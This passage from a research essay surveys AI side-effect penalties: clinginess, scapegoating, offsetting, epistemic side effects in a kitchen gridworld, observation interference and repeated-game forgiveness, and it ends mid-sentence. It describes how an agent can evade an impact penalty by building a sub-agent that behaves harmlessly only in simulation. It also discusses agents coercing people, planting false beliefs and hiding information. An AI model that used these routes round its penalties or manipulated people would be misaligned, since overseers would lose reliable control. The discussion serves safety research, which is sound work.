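A machine held responsible for people's reactions to its actions has a reason to prevent those reactions. Turner used the term *clinginess* for a machine that avoids causing change and also stops others from causing it. Suppose someone asks such a machine to develop a cancer cure with as few side effects as possible. It might find the cure and keep it secret, because if it told anyone, doctors would cure a great many people. Turner thought that in the extreme case the machine would hold everyone in stasis.

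A machine that isn't penalized for people's reactions can engage in *scapegoating*, which means getting people to do things it would be penalized for doing itself. It can threaten them or, if it can act on them directly, force them. The turn-by-turn rule leaves out what the person does, so it is safe only if nothing the machine does can corrupt the person. Turner thought the problem went beyond this formula, and that every penalty based on effects lies somewhere between taking responsibility for everyone and assuming that everyone is incorruptible.

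Krakovna, replying in the comments, doubted the first half of the trade-off. Putting people in stasis is a very large effect, so a machine penalized for human reactions might learn to avoid influencing people unduly. This answers the extreme case well, but clinginess can also involve small restraints. Suppose the machine has to move the vase to do its job and predicts that the person will then break it. Locking the door for an hour may well count as a smaller change than a broken vase, in which case the machine will lock it.

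Turner answered that it is hard to count "stopped people from having effects" as an effect without encouraging offsetting. Krakovna noted that a machine that deflected an asteroid would have a reason to undo the deflection if it were penalized for any departure from the default history, because everything the survivors did would count as a departure.

Krakovna also objected to the turn-by-turn rule. Suppose the machine puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase falls off the end several turns later. By then, the vase is on the belt in both simulations and falls in both, so the machine gets no penalty. The rule therefore doesn't penalize an action's delayed effects, including any influence on people that takes time to work. Turner agreed that the post as written had this problem, and explained that the simulations were meant to run indefinitely, so that the fall would count on the turn when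 the machine put the vase on the belt.

Continuing the simulations solves the problem for belts. But to keep the person's decision off the list, the rule has to let the belt run while stopping the person, which requires telling the two apart. Krakovna suggested replacing the human in the rule with the whole environment, since other processes can also react to the machine. But if a machine opened a window and the thermostat turned up the heating, few people would excuse the machine for the heating bill because the thermostat had reacted.

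Krakovna thought the real trade-off might instead be between avoiding manipulation and avoiding offsetting. The inaction baseline discourages manipulation but can lead to offsetting, and the stepwise baseline does the reverse. Krakovna wondered whether some combination could avoid both problems.

### The open door

Designers who use the stepwise baseline usually add *inaction rollouts* to catch delayed effects like the vase on the belt. These rollouts simulate what would follow if the agent did nothing more. Krakovna and colleagues returned to delayed effects in their 2020 paper, and its door example shows that the rollouts aren't enough.

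An agent in a house has to open the door to go to a shop. The wind will knock over and break a vase inside unless the agent closes the door behind it. A broken vase carries a penalty of 1, and no other effects count.

When the agent opens the door, the look-ahead from the open door ends with a broken vase, and the look-ahead from doing nothing ends with a whole one. The agent therefore gets a penalty of 1. Now it is outside and can close the door or walk on. The stepwise baseline is now the outcome of doing nothing from this point, in which the door stays open and the vase breaks. Walking on is no worse than that, so it adds no penalty. Closing the door adds none either if the penalty counts only losses. If the penalty counts every difference from the baseline, saving the vase adds another 1.

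| After opening the door | Total with stepwise baseline, losses only | Total with stepwise baseline, any difference | Total compared with doing nothing since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it open | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Close it | 1 | 2 | 0 |

With the stepwise baseline, the agent has already incurred the penalty for the broken vase, so it gains nothing by saving it. If the agent is instead compared with one that never left the house, closing the door removes the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues recommend the second baseline for this reason, even though it permits offsetting and the stepwise baseline does not.

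The numbers in the table stay the same if the wind is replaced by a passer-by who will wander in through an open door and knock over the vase, because a Markov decision process treats a predictable person the same way as a predictable wind. If the door won't shut, the agent can still bring its penalty down to 0 by blocking the wind with a board or by keeping the passer-by out with a false story about a gas leak, though only the second is open to objection.

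Turner's turn-by-turn rule has the opposite problem. It never counts the passer-by's clumsiness against the agent, so the agent has no reason to close a working door, even if a burglar is watching from across the road. If the agent would benefit from the vase being broken, it can leave the door open for that purpose without penalty.

Closing the door on a passer-by is also a restraint, and most people would approve of it because the house isn't the passer-by's. Locking out the owner coming home is much harder to defend. The two cases differ in who has a right to come in, which isn't represented in the states or the transition probabilities.

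### Building someone else to do it

Turner later called responsibility a red herring in measuring impact. Attainable utility preservation measures only the agent's own abilities, regardless of who caused what. The agent can therefore act through others in another way, by building a second agent, or *sub-agent*, whose abilities don't count as the first agent's.

Stuart Armstrong worked through the loophole in a 2020 post, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. In its gridworld, the agent's task is complete when any robot reaches a blue button. The penalty depends on how quickly the agent itself could reach a red button. The agent can assemble a second robot from parts nearby.

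With the stepwise baseline, the agent builds the robot and then does nothing forever. Since doing nothing is also its default, the penalty from then on is 0 whatever the robot does. Only building the robot could incur a penalty, and the agent avoids that by programming the robot to stand still for two turns and then act freely. The agent is never penalized because, at every stage, its own shortest path to the red button is as long as it would have been under the baseline.

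Looking ahead helps only in part. Every look-ahead assumes that the agent will follow a particular policy, and the agent can program the robot to be harmless only while it sees the agent following that policy. Because the agent does something else in reality, the robot is restricted only in the simulation. This trick fails if the look-ahead assumes that the agent does nothing, because the agent really is doing nothing. The robot then can't tell the simulation from reality, so it stays under some restrictions.

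Krakovna objected, in the comments on Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, that building the robot goes unpenalized only because of how the designer chose the goals. A designer could add the goal of reaching any state other than the one before the robot existed. The look-ahead after building the robot would then differ from the look-ahead after doing nothing, and the agent would be penalized. This doesn't require a definition of a sub-agent, which Armstrong considers an unsolved and perhaps unsolvable problem. Armstrong replied that some penalty isn't enough. Building the robot has to incur a larger penalty than the other ways of getting the job done, and a plan that is penalized once and never again may have the smallest total penalty of any useful plan. That seems right, though the designer could still address it by adjusting the size of the penalty.

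The inaction baseline is harder to escape. In one layout, the agent's ability to press the red button rises above the baseline if it comes within eight squares of the button, so it has to take a long, winding corridor. The robot can take the short corridor past the button, because its position doesn't affect how far the agent would have to walk. But if the agent could shout "go south" and the robot would obey, the robot's nearness would count as the agent's own power. The agent therefore has to give up control of the robot to avoid the penalty. The robot is still constrained, because the agent's penalty would rise if the robot had to step on the red button to get through. Armstrong describes the result as weakening the rule from "do not have the power to press the button" to "do not press it".

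Some measures don't have this gap. If the penalty compares facts about the world, such as whether the red button is down, it makes no difference who pressed it, and with an inaction baseline the agent gains nothing by using a sub-agent. But a measure that ignores who did what also penalizes the agent for everything people do in response, which brings back clinginess.

Armstrong's general point is that when a penalty depends on what an agent could do later, the agent can lower it by restricting its own future options. It could roll a boulder past the button instead of using a robot, and it makes no sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn. It could also use a person, who doesn't have to be built. The penalty would stay low because people usually won't take orders from the agent.

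Something similar happens in current software without anyone planning it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that delegates a task to a second agent, which uses a third party's add-on to call an outside service and receives sensitive data. The log records the second agent's call but not that the first agent started the task. Even with a complete log, there may be no single culprit. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that a group of agents can behave in ways that none of them does alone.

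### Dividing the responsibility

Turner's rules either list an effect or leave it out, but the machine and the person could share responsibility for breaking the vase. Turner suspected that a better rule might need some equivalent of the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory that credits each participant with what they add, averaged over every order in which they could join.

Mu and Najib (2026), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, developed such a rule. In their example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction and neither brakes, so they crash. Had they braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. Even with both braking, there was a 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 chance of a crash, which leaves 0.88 to share out. To see what one car's choice contributes, the method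 keeps that choice fixed and lets everyone else do their best to prevent the crash. The first car's share is

½ × (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ × (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

and the second car's is 0.24. The first car gets the larger share because it had the better chance of stopping.

The vase breaks only if the machine pushes it and the person strikes it. Either of them could have prevented the damage for certain, so each gets ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. An even split looks reasonable here, but the shares stay the same if the machine pushes the vase within reach and holds a gun to the person's head, because the person could still refuse. The formula includes what the person was able to do but not what would have happened to them if they had refused. Mu and Najib state that they aren't trying to formalize moral responsibility, and this example shows how much their formula would leave out if it were used for that.

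Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, divided an action's effect into the part that passes through the agents' later choices and the part that passes through changes in the world. In their simulation, a clinician and an AI system treat a patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI's recommendation at step 10, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success. About 45.6% of that effect comes from how the clinician and the AI would have responded afterwards, and 54.4% from changes in the patient's condition. The researchers suggest that a clinician who couldn't have been expected to predict the AI's responses should bear 73.5% of the blame rather than all of it.

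This is close to what Turner wanted, a measure of how much of an effect passes through other people. For the pushed vase, however, an investigator looking back and a machine planning ahead would get opposite answers. The investigator starts with the vase pushed and broken, and asks what leaving it alone would have changed. If the push stays but the person acts as they would have without it, the vase survives, so the whole effect runs through the person. The machine starts with the vase in its place and calculates what pushing it would change. If the vase stays put but the person acts as though the machine had pushed it, the vase again survives, so none of the effect runs through the person and all of it runs through the vase's position. This second calculation uses the same comparison as Turner's fixed-options rule and fails here for the same reason.

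George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, measured responsibility by the options that one agent takes from another. If a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path, its score is

(V_expected − V_actual) / V_expected

where V_actual measures the range of movements the pedestrian can still make without a collision, and V_expected is what that range would have been if the robot had done what people normally expect of it. If the robot's manoeuvre reduces the range from 100 to 40, the score is 0.6. A machine that locks people in would score highly, so the measure can detect clinginess. It wouldn't detect scapegoating, because pushing a vase within someone's reach takes no movements away from them. And a robot that does what people expect scores 0 by definition, however little room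 it leaves. The social norm is part of the baseline.

### Telling influence from coercion

Turner asked whether one can distinguish, without relying on values, a machine that makes someone break a vase at gunpoint from one that does something after which the person decides to break it. Turner's post also lists ways to start a forest fire: lighting it, persuading someone to light it, inciting someone unintentionally but predictably, setting off a chain of events that convinces someone, and causing a tiny disturbance that eventually leads to a fire. Turner saw no literal difference in responsibility between these for a machine that foresees everything.

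Definitions of coercion tend to depend on values. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) cites Wood's definition of coercion as reducing someone's acceptable choices to one. The word "acceptable" is essential because someone at gunpoint still has two choices. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), which gives a formal account, notes that a threat works only if it affects something the person values. But what a person values or finds acceptable is a fact about that person. A machine could in principle learn such facts, for instance that people prefer not to be shot, without a theory of right and wrong.

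Moral judgement is harder to avoid in choosing the baseline. A threat proposes to make someone worse off, and philosophers disagree about "worse than what", much as researchers disagree about the baseline for side effects. *Coercion* (2026), a lecture handout, contrasts two answers. Robert Nozick compared a proposal with the normal course of events. Harry Frankfurt objected that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than usual without threatening them, and proposed a "subtraction baseline", which removes the proposer's own contribution. Frankfurt's baseline is very close to the inaction baseline.

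Suppose a household robot brings a woman her medicine every morning, and one day it refuses unless she breaks the vase. This is a threat if the baseline is a normal morning, but an offer if the baseline is a world without the robot, where she wouldn't have had the medicine anyway. Most people would call it a threat because the robot is supposed to bring the medicine, which is a judgement about what it owes her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* list several theorists who build such judgements into the baseline. One of them, Alan Wertheimer, holds that several baselines are useful and that the choice depends on what is at issue.

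Much influence involves no threat, and definitions of manipulation differ on whether it counts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as deliberately bypassing or weakening someone's capacity to reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. Suppose the machine says nothing and puts the vase beside a person it knows to be short-tempered. This is manipulation by the second definition, because the person doesn't know what the machine is trying to do. It is doubtful whether it meets the first, because the person can reason as well as before. The law doesn't settle the question, since *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) describes the definition as contested and varying between fields.

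Fully separating influence from coercion therefore seems to require judging what people are entitled to expect from each other. Turner came close to this view in 2018, thinking it less likely than before that a concise solution could avoid such judgements. This matters because Turner originally wanted these penalties to work even if a machine had learned the wrong values.

A narrower test, however, would be whether the machine's plan uses the person's reaction as a means. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* supports a test of this kind. It observes that most recent accounts explain coercion by how the victim's situation changes, and argues for attending to the coercer. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, showed how to train an agent whose plans don't use people's reactions this way. The designer marks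 some parts of the state as "delicate", such as a user's political beliefs. When the agent evaluates an action, it calculates the reward as if the delicate parts had developed as they would under a default action, so benefits that arrive through those parts don't count.

If the designer marks the person's decision about the vase as delicate and includes the side-effect penalty in the reward, the agent gains nothing by provoking or preventing that decision. This removes the motives for both scapegoating and clinginess, whereas neither of Turner's options removes both. The designer still has to say what is delicate, and the calculation needs a causal model because experiments alone can't reveal these effects beyond a single time step. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that an agent with no incentive to influence something may still influence it systematically, as a by-product of pursuing something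 else. For example, an agent trained this way wouldn't push the vase towards a short-tempered person to get it broken, but it might push it there because it was in the way. They consider the method safe only where accidental influence is unlikely to do harm.

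## The kitchen cupboards: when the world is intact but people's beliefs about it are wrong

In the examples so far, everyone can see the vase. But people also rely on beliefs about things they can't see, such as what is in the fridge, and a robot can make those beliefs wrong without breaking anything. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) introduced the term *epistemic side effect* for a change to what agents know or believe that the robot's objective didn't explicitly ask for. The usual reward functions do nothing to prevent such changes, because they depend on the state of the world and not on anyone's beliefs about it.

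The first kind of epistemic side effect is a false belief. A robot can cause one by telling someone something untrue, by doing something that onlookers misinterpret, or by changing the world when nobody is watching. The second kind is ignorance, as when a robot moves things and people no longer know where to find them. The robot can also lose track of things itself, for example if it clears a table by throwing everything over its shoulder.

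The third kind is a true belief that does harm. Suppose there is a pandemic, and Bob wrongly believes that the mall is closed and that it would be safe to go there if it were open. His virtual assistant tells him that it is open, so he goes and gets infected. This true information was dangerous because Bob still believed that going was safe. True beliefs can also do harm by revealing private information, such as plans for a surprise party.

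In a talk on the same work, McIlraith (2023) argued that these effects may be more dangerous than physical ones. People can see a broken vase and respond to it, but a false belief is hard to predict or detect because it is inside someone's head.

### Losing knowledge without changing your mind

Klassen and colleagues count a belief as knowledge only if it is true, so a person can lose knowledge while their beliefs stay the same. Suppose you believe there is chocolate cake in the fridge, and there is. If someone eats it without telling you, you still believe the cake is there, but you no longer know it.

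This makes it a mistake to measure the damage by how much people's beliefs change. Secretly eating the cake would score zero, while telling you about it would count as a change. A robot penalized for changing beliefs would have a reason to eat the cake and say nothing.

### What a state is worth to someone who can't see all of it

In a Markov decision process, the agent sees the whole state, but in a *partially observable* Markov decision process, it gets only observations, such as the view from where it is standing. It has to choose its actions based on its *history* h, the sequence of everything it has done and observed so far.

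How well things go for an agent depends on its beliefs as well as on the state of the world. Suppose the dishes are in the left cupboard, and each cupboard opened gives a reward of −1. Someone who saw the dishes being put there opens one cupboard, for a total of −1, while someone who thinks they are in the right cupboard opens two, for a total of −2, even though the kitchen is in the same state.

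Averaging the two values doesn't solve the problem. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, showed that the value V(s) of a state s is generally not well defined in this setting. An average would require the probability of each history given the state. But histories have different lengths, and the state doesn't indicate how much time has passed, so in general there is no such probability. They instead use V(h, s), the total reward the agent can expect if it is in state s with history h, because the history determines what the agent will do and the state determines how the world will respond.

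They also tested the idea on learning agents. In one task, the agent comes to a fork where one branch leads to "heaven" and the other to "hell", and it can find out which is which only by visiting a priest first. An agent that has seen the priest has better prospects at the fork than one that hasn't, but a method that estimates values from the state alone has to give both the same value. In the two versions of this task, only the agents trained with values based on both the history and the state learned to solve it.

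Klassen and colleagues used V(h, s) to make a robot take a person's beliefs into account. The robot acts first and sees everything. Then the person acts, seeing only part of the state. The robot's reward at each step is

r′ = α₁ · r, on every step except the last

r′ = α₁ · r + γ · α₂ · E[V(h, s)], on the last step

Here r is the robot's ordinary reward, s is the state in which it leaves the world, and h is what the person has observed of the robot's work. V is the person's value function. The robot doesn't know what the person wants, so E averages over the value functions the person might have, weighted by how likely each is. α₁ and α₂ set how much the robot's task and the person's future value count. The last term adapts the researchers' earlier method of rewarding an agent for other agents' future value. That method assumed that every agent could see everything.

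### Five experiments in a kitchen

The kitchen is a gridworld with an oven, a fridge, a corner cupboard and a right-hand cupboard. The robot cooks a meal and leaves. The person, who saw none of this, then comes in and can't see into closed cupboards. Each action carries a penalty of 1 for whoever takes it. The researchers compared their method with an unmodified robot, which considers only its own task, and with a robot that considers the person's prospects but assumes the person can see everything.

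In experiments A, B and C, the utensils start in the corner cupboard and the dishes in the right-hand one. The robot needs both and can leave them in either cupboard afterwards. The person wants either the utensils or the dishes, which the robot considers equally likely, and looks first in the cupboard where those items started.

The unmodified robot leaves everything in the corner cupboard because that is quickest. The robot that assumes the person can see everything leaves it all in the right-hand cupboard, which would save steps for a person who knew it was there. The robot using the proposed method puts each thing back where it found it. In case A the person wants the dishes, and in case B the utensils. In both, the person tries the other cupboard if the first is wrong. In case C the person wants the dishes but gives up after one cupboard, and the robot doesn't know this.

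In D the floor is wet, but the person can tell only from a sign in the middle of the room. If the robot takes the shortest route, it knocks the sign down and the person slips, which carries a penalty of 10. The robot using the proposed method walks around the sign. The robot that assumes the person can see everything doesn't, because it expects the person to see the water without the sign.

In E, the right-hand cupboard contains expired food that the person doesn't know about. If the robot leaves the door open, the person sees the food but doesn't realize it has expired, eats it and gets sick. The penalty is 3 for the extra time and 5 for the sickness. With the proposed method, the robot closes the door.

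| Experiment | Cost to the person, unmodified robot | Cost to the person, robot that assumes full sight | Cost to the person, proposed method | Extra cost to the robot of the proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wants the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| B: wants the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| C: wants the dishes, tries one cupboard | Can't finish | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| D: wet floor | 10 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
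| E: expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1 |

The robot that assumes full sight was lucky in C. If that person had wanted the utensils, they would have looked in the corner cupboard, found nothing and given up.

In the cupboard experiments, whether the robot puts things back depends on the weights. Leaving everything in the corner adds either 7 steps or none to the person's task, 3.5 on average, while putting things back adds 4 to the robot's. The robot puts things back because the researchers set α₁ to 1 and α₂ to 4.01, so the person's 3.5 steps count as about 14. With equal weights, the robot wouldn't put everything back, and the person in C might then be unable to finish. The robot's model didn't include anyone who gives up after one cupboard, so C came out well only because putting things back suits that person too.

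### Why a reachability test misses the harm

Suppose the unmodified robot has just left the dishes in the corner cupboard. It could move them back at any time, so with γ = 1 the reachability of the earlier state is 1, and the unreachability penalty is 0. Relative reachability is also 0, because the robot can still reach every arrangement it could reach before. A γ below 1 adds a small penalty for the extra steps, but it is the same whether or not anyone knows where the dishes are. By these measures the move is harmless, yet in C the person goes without dishes that are a few steps away.

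Measuring reachability for the person instead of the robot doesn't fix this by itself. The formula takes the maximum over all policies, including walking straight to the corner cupboard. The person could physically do this but has no way of knowing that it is the right cupboard. The formula describes what the person can really do only if the maximum is restricted to policies that depend on what they have observed.

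Beliefs can make a large difference to reachability. If a cup is in one of ten cupboards and γ is 0.9 per cupboard opened, reachability is 0.9 for someone who knows which cupboard it is in. For someone who has no idea and opens them in any order, it is about 0.59. For someone who is sure the cup is in a different cupboard and won't look anywhere else, it is 0.

Beliefs also complicate undoing. If the robot returns the dishes before anyone has looked for them, the person's old belief is true again and nothing has been lost. But if the person has already found the right-hand cupboard empty and discovered the dishes in the corner, putting the dishes back repeats the harm by making the person's new belief false. It would be better to leave the dishes where they are, or to move them and tell the person. Telling the person is a form of *compensation*, a later action that makes up for an earlier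 one without restoring the earlier state.

### What the experiments leave out

The researchers wrote the person's possible policies by hand, but a robot in a real home would have to learn them. An earlier workshop version, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, suggests that the robot could imagine different things the person might want and train a simulated person for each. The robot would need to know what the person can see. The simulated people would also tend to search sensibly, which would leave out the person in C.

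There is only one person, who arrives after the robot has finished, so nobody watches the robot, interrupts it or moves the dishes while it is cooking. Klassen and colleagues note that with several people, a change that helps one may hurt another. They designed each scenario to illustrate a property of the method, so the column of zeros shows that the idea can work, but not how often it would.

The method also has no explicit model of what the person believes. Beliefs matter only through their effect on the person's actions and reward, so it is hard to represent a person whose aim is to learn something, such as where the fuse box is. A false belief also carries no penalty unless it reduces the person's reward. If it made the person better off, the robot could even get more reward by causing it. Klassen and colleagues point out that some people would object to a false belief even if it did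 no harm, although parents who tell their children about the tooth fairy evidently accept some false beliefs.

### Does protecting beliefs restrict people?

In experiment E, the robot protects the person by keeping them ignorant. The expired food is still in the cupboard for whoever opens it next, but the experiment ends before that can happen. A person in the robot's place could say "don't eat that", but this robot has no way to speak.

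The workshop version warns that systems trying to guide people's mental states could become oppressive, and gives the example of a news app that hides bad news to avoid upsetting its readers. The later paper mentions a reward, designed by other researchers, for keeping a person's beliefs stable. The reward was not meant as a safety measure, and Klassen and colleagues comment that stable beliefs may be undesirable when the world is changing. A robot can keep beliefs stable by hiding changes or by preventing any that people would notice.

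Rewarding true beliefs instead removes the robot's reason to hide changes, but not its reason to prevent them. Suppose one flatmate wants the dishes closer to the sink and moves them, which makes everyone else's beliefs about where they are false. The robot could tell everyone about the move, but it could also quietly put the dishes back, which is *clinginess* again.

The kitchen method has the same weakness when a third party is involved, because E[V(h, s)] falls if the dishes move, whoever moved them. Klassen and colleagues suggest an optional cap, under which the robot gets no credit for making the person better off than they were at the start. The cap limits unrequested help, but it still uses the starting state as the baseline, as did the penalties that made the agent in the restaurant take the sushi. If the flatmate's change leaves the other person worse off than at the start, the robot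 can still gain by reversing it. None of the five experiments tests this, because none includes anyone else who moves things.

An assistant that wants exactly what the person wants can still have a reason to hide things. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, studied actions that give the person less information than another action with the same effect on the world. In one example, someone is choosing which of ten versions of a program to install, and only the assistant knows which ones are compatible with the rest of the system. If it can't tell the person, the best it can do is remove the incompatible versions from the list.

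Emmons and colleagues proved that this reason disappears if the assistant can send messages freely, because there is then always a best solution in which it hides nothing. They add that real messages take time to read and people can misunderstand them. For the kitchen, the result suggests letting the robot communicate with people before giving it more control over what they see.

A second reason is human error. Suppose a person has to choose between two settings. One is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A summary would tell the person which is better, and a full manual would also tell them by how much. Emmons and colleagues assume that people make more mistakes when the options are closer in value. Under one version of their formula, a person with the summary expects the better setting to be worth 4 and chooses it 98% of the time, for an average of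 3.93. With the manual, the person chooses correctly only 73% of the time when the difference is 1, and the average falls to 3.86. The assistant therefore offers the summary. The person could find out everything the assistant knows, so a channel for sharing private information doesn't remove the incentive to withhold the manual.

In their simulation, a person chose among five products, and an assistant could hide some of them. When the person chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding as many as it could, which amounts to making the choice itself. When the person chose more carefully, hiding too many kept the person from using what they knew. An assistant that thinks someone has poor judgement therefore has a strong reason to decide for them, and it may be wrong about their judgement.

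### Planning for what people will believe

Later work has made beliefs explicit. *Planning with Epistemic Preferences* (Klassen, Muise and McIlraith, 2023) extended an automated planner (a program that searches for a sequence of actions that achieves a goal) to also accept preferences about what others should believe at the end. For example, the goal could be to move an object to the kitchen, with a preference that Bob knows where it went and Alice doesn't.

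The method turns each relevant statement about beliefs, such as "Bob believes the object is in the kitchen", into an ordinary fact that an existing planner can handle, and turns unmet preferences into penalties. The researchers proved that the best plan for the translated problem is also best for the original. They can also generate preferences automatically, such as a preference for every agent to have a correct belief about every fact. This lets them penalize false beliefs directly, which the kitchen method couldn't do.

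One test problem has eight agents, each with a secret, who move around and make announcements that may be false. Without preferences about beliefs, the planner reached the goal in 7 actions. With preferences for everyone to have true beliefs, it found a 32-action plan that satisfied 60 of the 128 preferences. No plan could have satisfied more than 64, because half the preferences contradict the other half. Keeping the agents well informed was possible here but took more than four times as many actions. The tests covered only beliefs about facts, because the method is much slower with beliefs about other agents' beliefs.

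In this test, agents believe an announcement only if it doesn't contradict what they already believe. Telling an agent the truth therefore can't correct a false belief, which makes a lie harder to undo than putting a dish in the wrong place. The planner can also be used to mislead agents. When set to maximize misconceptions in the same problem, it satisfied 52 preferences in 27 actions. "True" here means what the planning agent believes, so if that agent is mistaken, it will spread its mistakes.

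*An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (Shekhar, Favier and Alami, 2024) presents another planner, which accounts for what people miss while they are out of the room. In its main example, a person and a robot sort cubes into two boxes, and the cubes from each table have to end up together. While the person is at the other table, the robot puts a cube in one of the boxes. If the boxes are opaque, the person can't tell which one it used. The robot can tell them, wait for them to ask, or save one cube and put it in the right box once they are back to see it. All three options inform the person without limiting what they can do, though the last one delays the robot. The planner corrects only the beliefs that matter for the task.

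In *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (Kolb, Garg and colleagues, 2026), a robot follows someone through a house where most things have moved. It uses the person's position and the direction they are facing to estimate which objects they have seen, and it keeps a map of where they think everything is. When the person starts an activity such as cooking, the robot tells them about relevant objects that aren't where they expect. The researchers measured the system's accuracy in a simulator and ran it on a real robot. The robot needs a starting map of the house, and someone has to tell it when objects are brought in or taken out.

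A simpler approach doesn't model beliefs. In the household tasks of *RobotAgentBench* (2026), the robot has a written record of where things belong, returns misplaced objects and leaves correctly placed ones alone. If everyone in the house also knows where things belong, this keeps most of their beliefs about where things are true. It fails when someone has deliberately put something in an unusual place and expects to find it there.

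Explicit models of belief have drawbacks. *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which argues for such models in systems built on language models, acknowledges that they can be brittle and accumulate errors. It also warns that a system could threaten mental privacy by inferring how stable or easily influenced someone's beliefs are. Kolb and colleagues' robot has to watch where a person goes and which way they face to know what that person has missed, whereas a robot that puts the dishes back where it found them doesn't need to watch anyone.

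## Repeated games: when an act can be taken back but not forgotten

In a repeated game, the harm comes from what the other player has seen and remembers. The simplest example is the *repeated prisoner's dilemma*. In each round, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting always brings more points in the current round, but two cooperators do better than two defectors.

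Nothing physical carries over from one round to the next in a repeated game. If the model leaves out the players' memories, the game has only one state, and every action leads back to it. Unreachability and relative reachability are therefore always 0, so by those measures defecting changes nothing.

### What one defection costs

Suppose a point in the next round is worth γ = 0.9 of a point now. Mutual cooperation forever is then worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 to each player. How much a player loses by defecting in the first round depends on how the partner responds.

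A partner who plays *grim trigger* cooperates until either player defects, and then defects forever. The defector gets 5 at once and at most 1 in each of the nine later rounds, for a total of at most 5 + 9 = 14. Going back to cooperation right away lowers the total to 5, because the partner keeps defecting and the cooperator gets 0 in every later round.

A partner who plays *tit-for-tat* cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Someone who defects once and then cooperates gets 5, then 0, then 3 in every later round, for a total of 5 + 0 + 0.81 × 30 = 29.3. *Generous tit-for-tat* follows the same rule but sometimes cooperates after a defection.

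| Partner's strategy | Response to one defection | Defector's total | Loss compared with 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | Defects forever | 14 | 16 |
| Tit-for-tat | Defects once | 29.3 | 0.7 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, overlooks 1 in 5 | Defects once, with probability 0.8 | 29.84 | 0.16 |

The same act in the same physical situation can mean a loss of 0.16 points or 16. Too much forgiveness, however, rewards defection. A defector gains 2 points now and, if the partner overlooks defections with probability q, loses 0.9 × 3 × (1 − q) points in the next round. If q is above about 0.26, the defector gains more than it loses. The mathematician Karl Sigmund, who worked on generosity with Martin Nowak, said in Discover, "You should not be too tolerant, but not too intolerant, either."

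### When moves are sometimes mistaken

Generosity matters more when players make mistakes. Suppose two people play tit-for-tat and one defects by accident. The other defects in the next round, while the first goes back to cooperating, and they keep taking turns exploiting each other until someone makes another mistake. That mistake may restore cooperation or leave them both defecting. Over a long game, all four combinations of moves become equally common, however rare the mistakes are, and each player averages (3 + 5 + 0 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points per round, the same as if both chose their moves by tossing a coin.

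*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compared three remedies, including generosity and a different strategy called *Pavlov*, or win-stay, lose-shift. Pavlov repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and switches after 1 or 0. *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift that outperforms tit-for-tat* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1993) had reported its unexpected success in evolutionary simulations.

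The third remedy is contrition. A player of *contrite tit-for-tat* tracks whether each player is in good or bad standing. Defecting against someone in good standing puts a player in bad standing, and cooperating restores good standing. Defecting against someone in bad standing is fair punishment and doesn't damage the punisher's standing. A contrite player defects only when it is in good standing and its partner isn't. After an accidental defection, the offender therefore cooperates and accepts one round of punishment, and then both cooperate again.

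The next table shows what happens when both players use the same strategy, one defects by mistake in the first round, and neither makes another mistake.

| Strategy of both players | Total for the player who slipped | Total for the other player |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 14 | 9 |
| Tit-for-tat | 26.3 | 23.7 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, overlooks 1 in 5 | 29.7 | 26.8 |
| Pavlov | 30.2 | 25.2 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 29.3 | 28.8 |

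The injured player does best with Contrition, losing only 1.2 points, because they score 5 in the punishment round. The offender can't take the first round back but can compensate for most of it in the second. With Pavlov, the player who slipped ends up slightly ahead, so a player would gain by slipping on purpose. Pavlov is also a poor defence against someone who always defects, because it cooperates every other round and loses 5 points to the defector each time.

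Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997), in *The logic of contrition*, found contrite tit-for-tat as good as ordinary tit-for-tat at invading a population of defectors, and much better at recovering from mistaken moves when both players use it. But it is vulnerable to mistakes in perception, because contrition can repair a mistake only if both players agree about who made it. Suppose Alice and Bob both cooperate, but Alice thinks Bob defected. She punishes him. Bob believes he has done nothing wrong, so he sees an unprovoked defection and punishes her. By then Alice thinks the matter is settled, so she considers Bob's defection unprovoked. They keep retaliating, each believing that the other started it.

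An observer can also try to work out whether a defection was a mistake. *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) gives a rule for how many defections k to forgive in h rounds:

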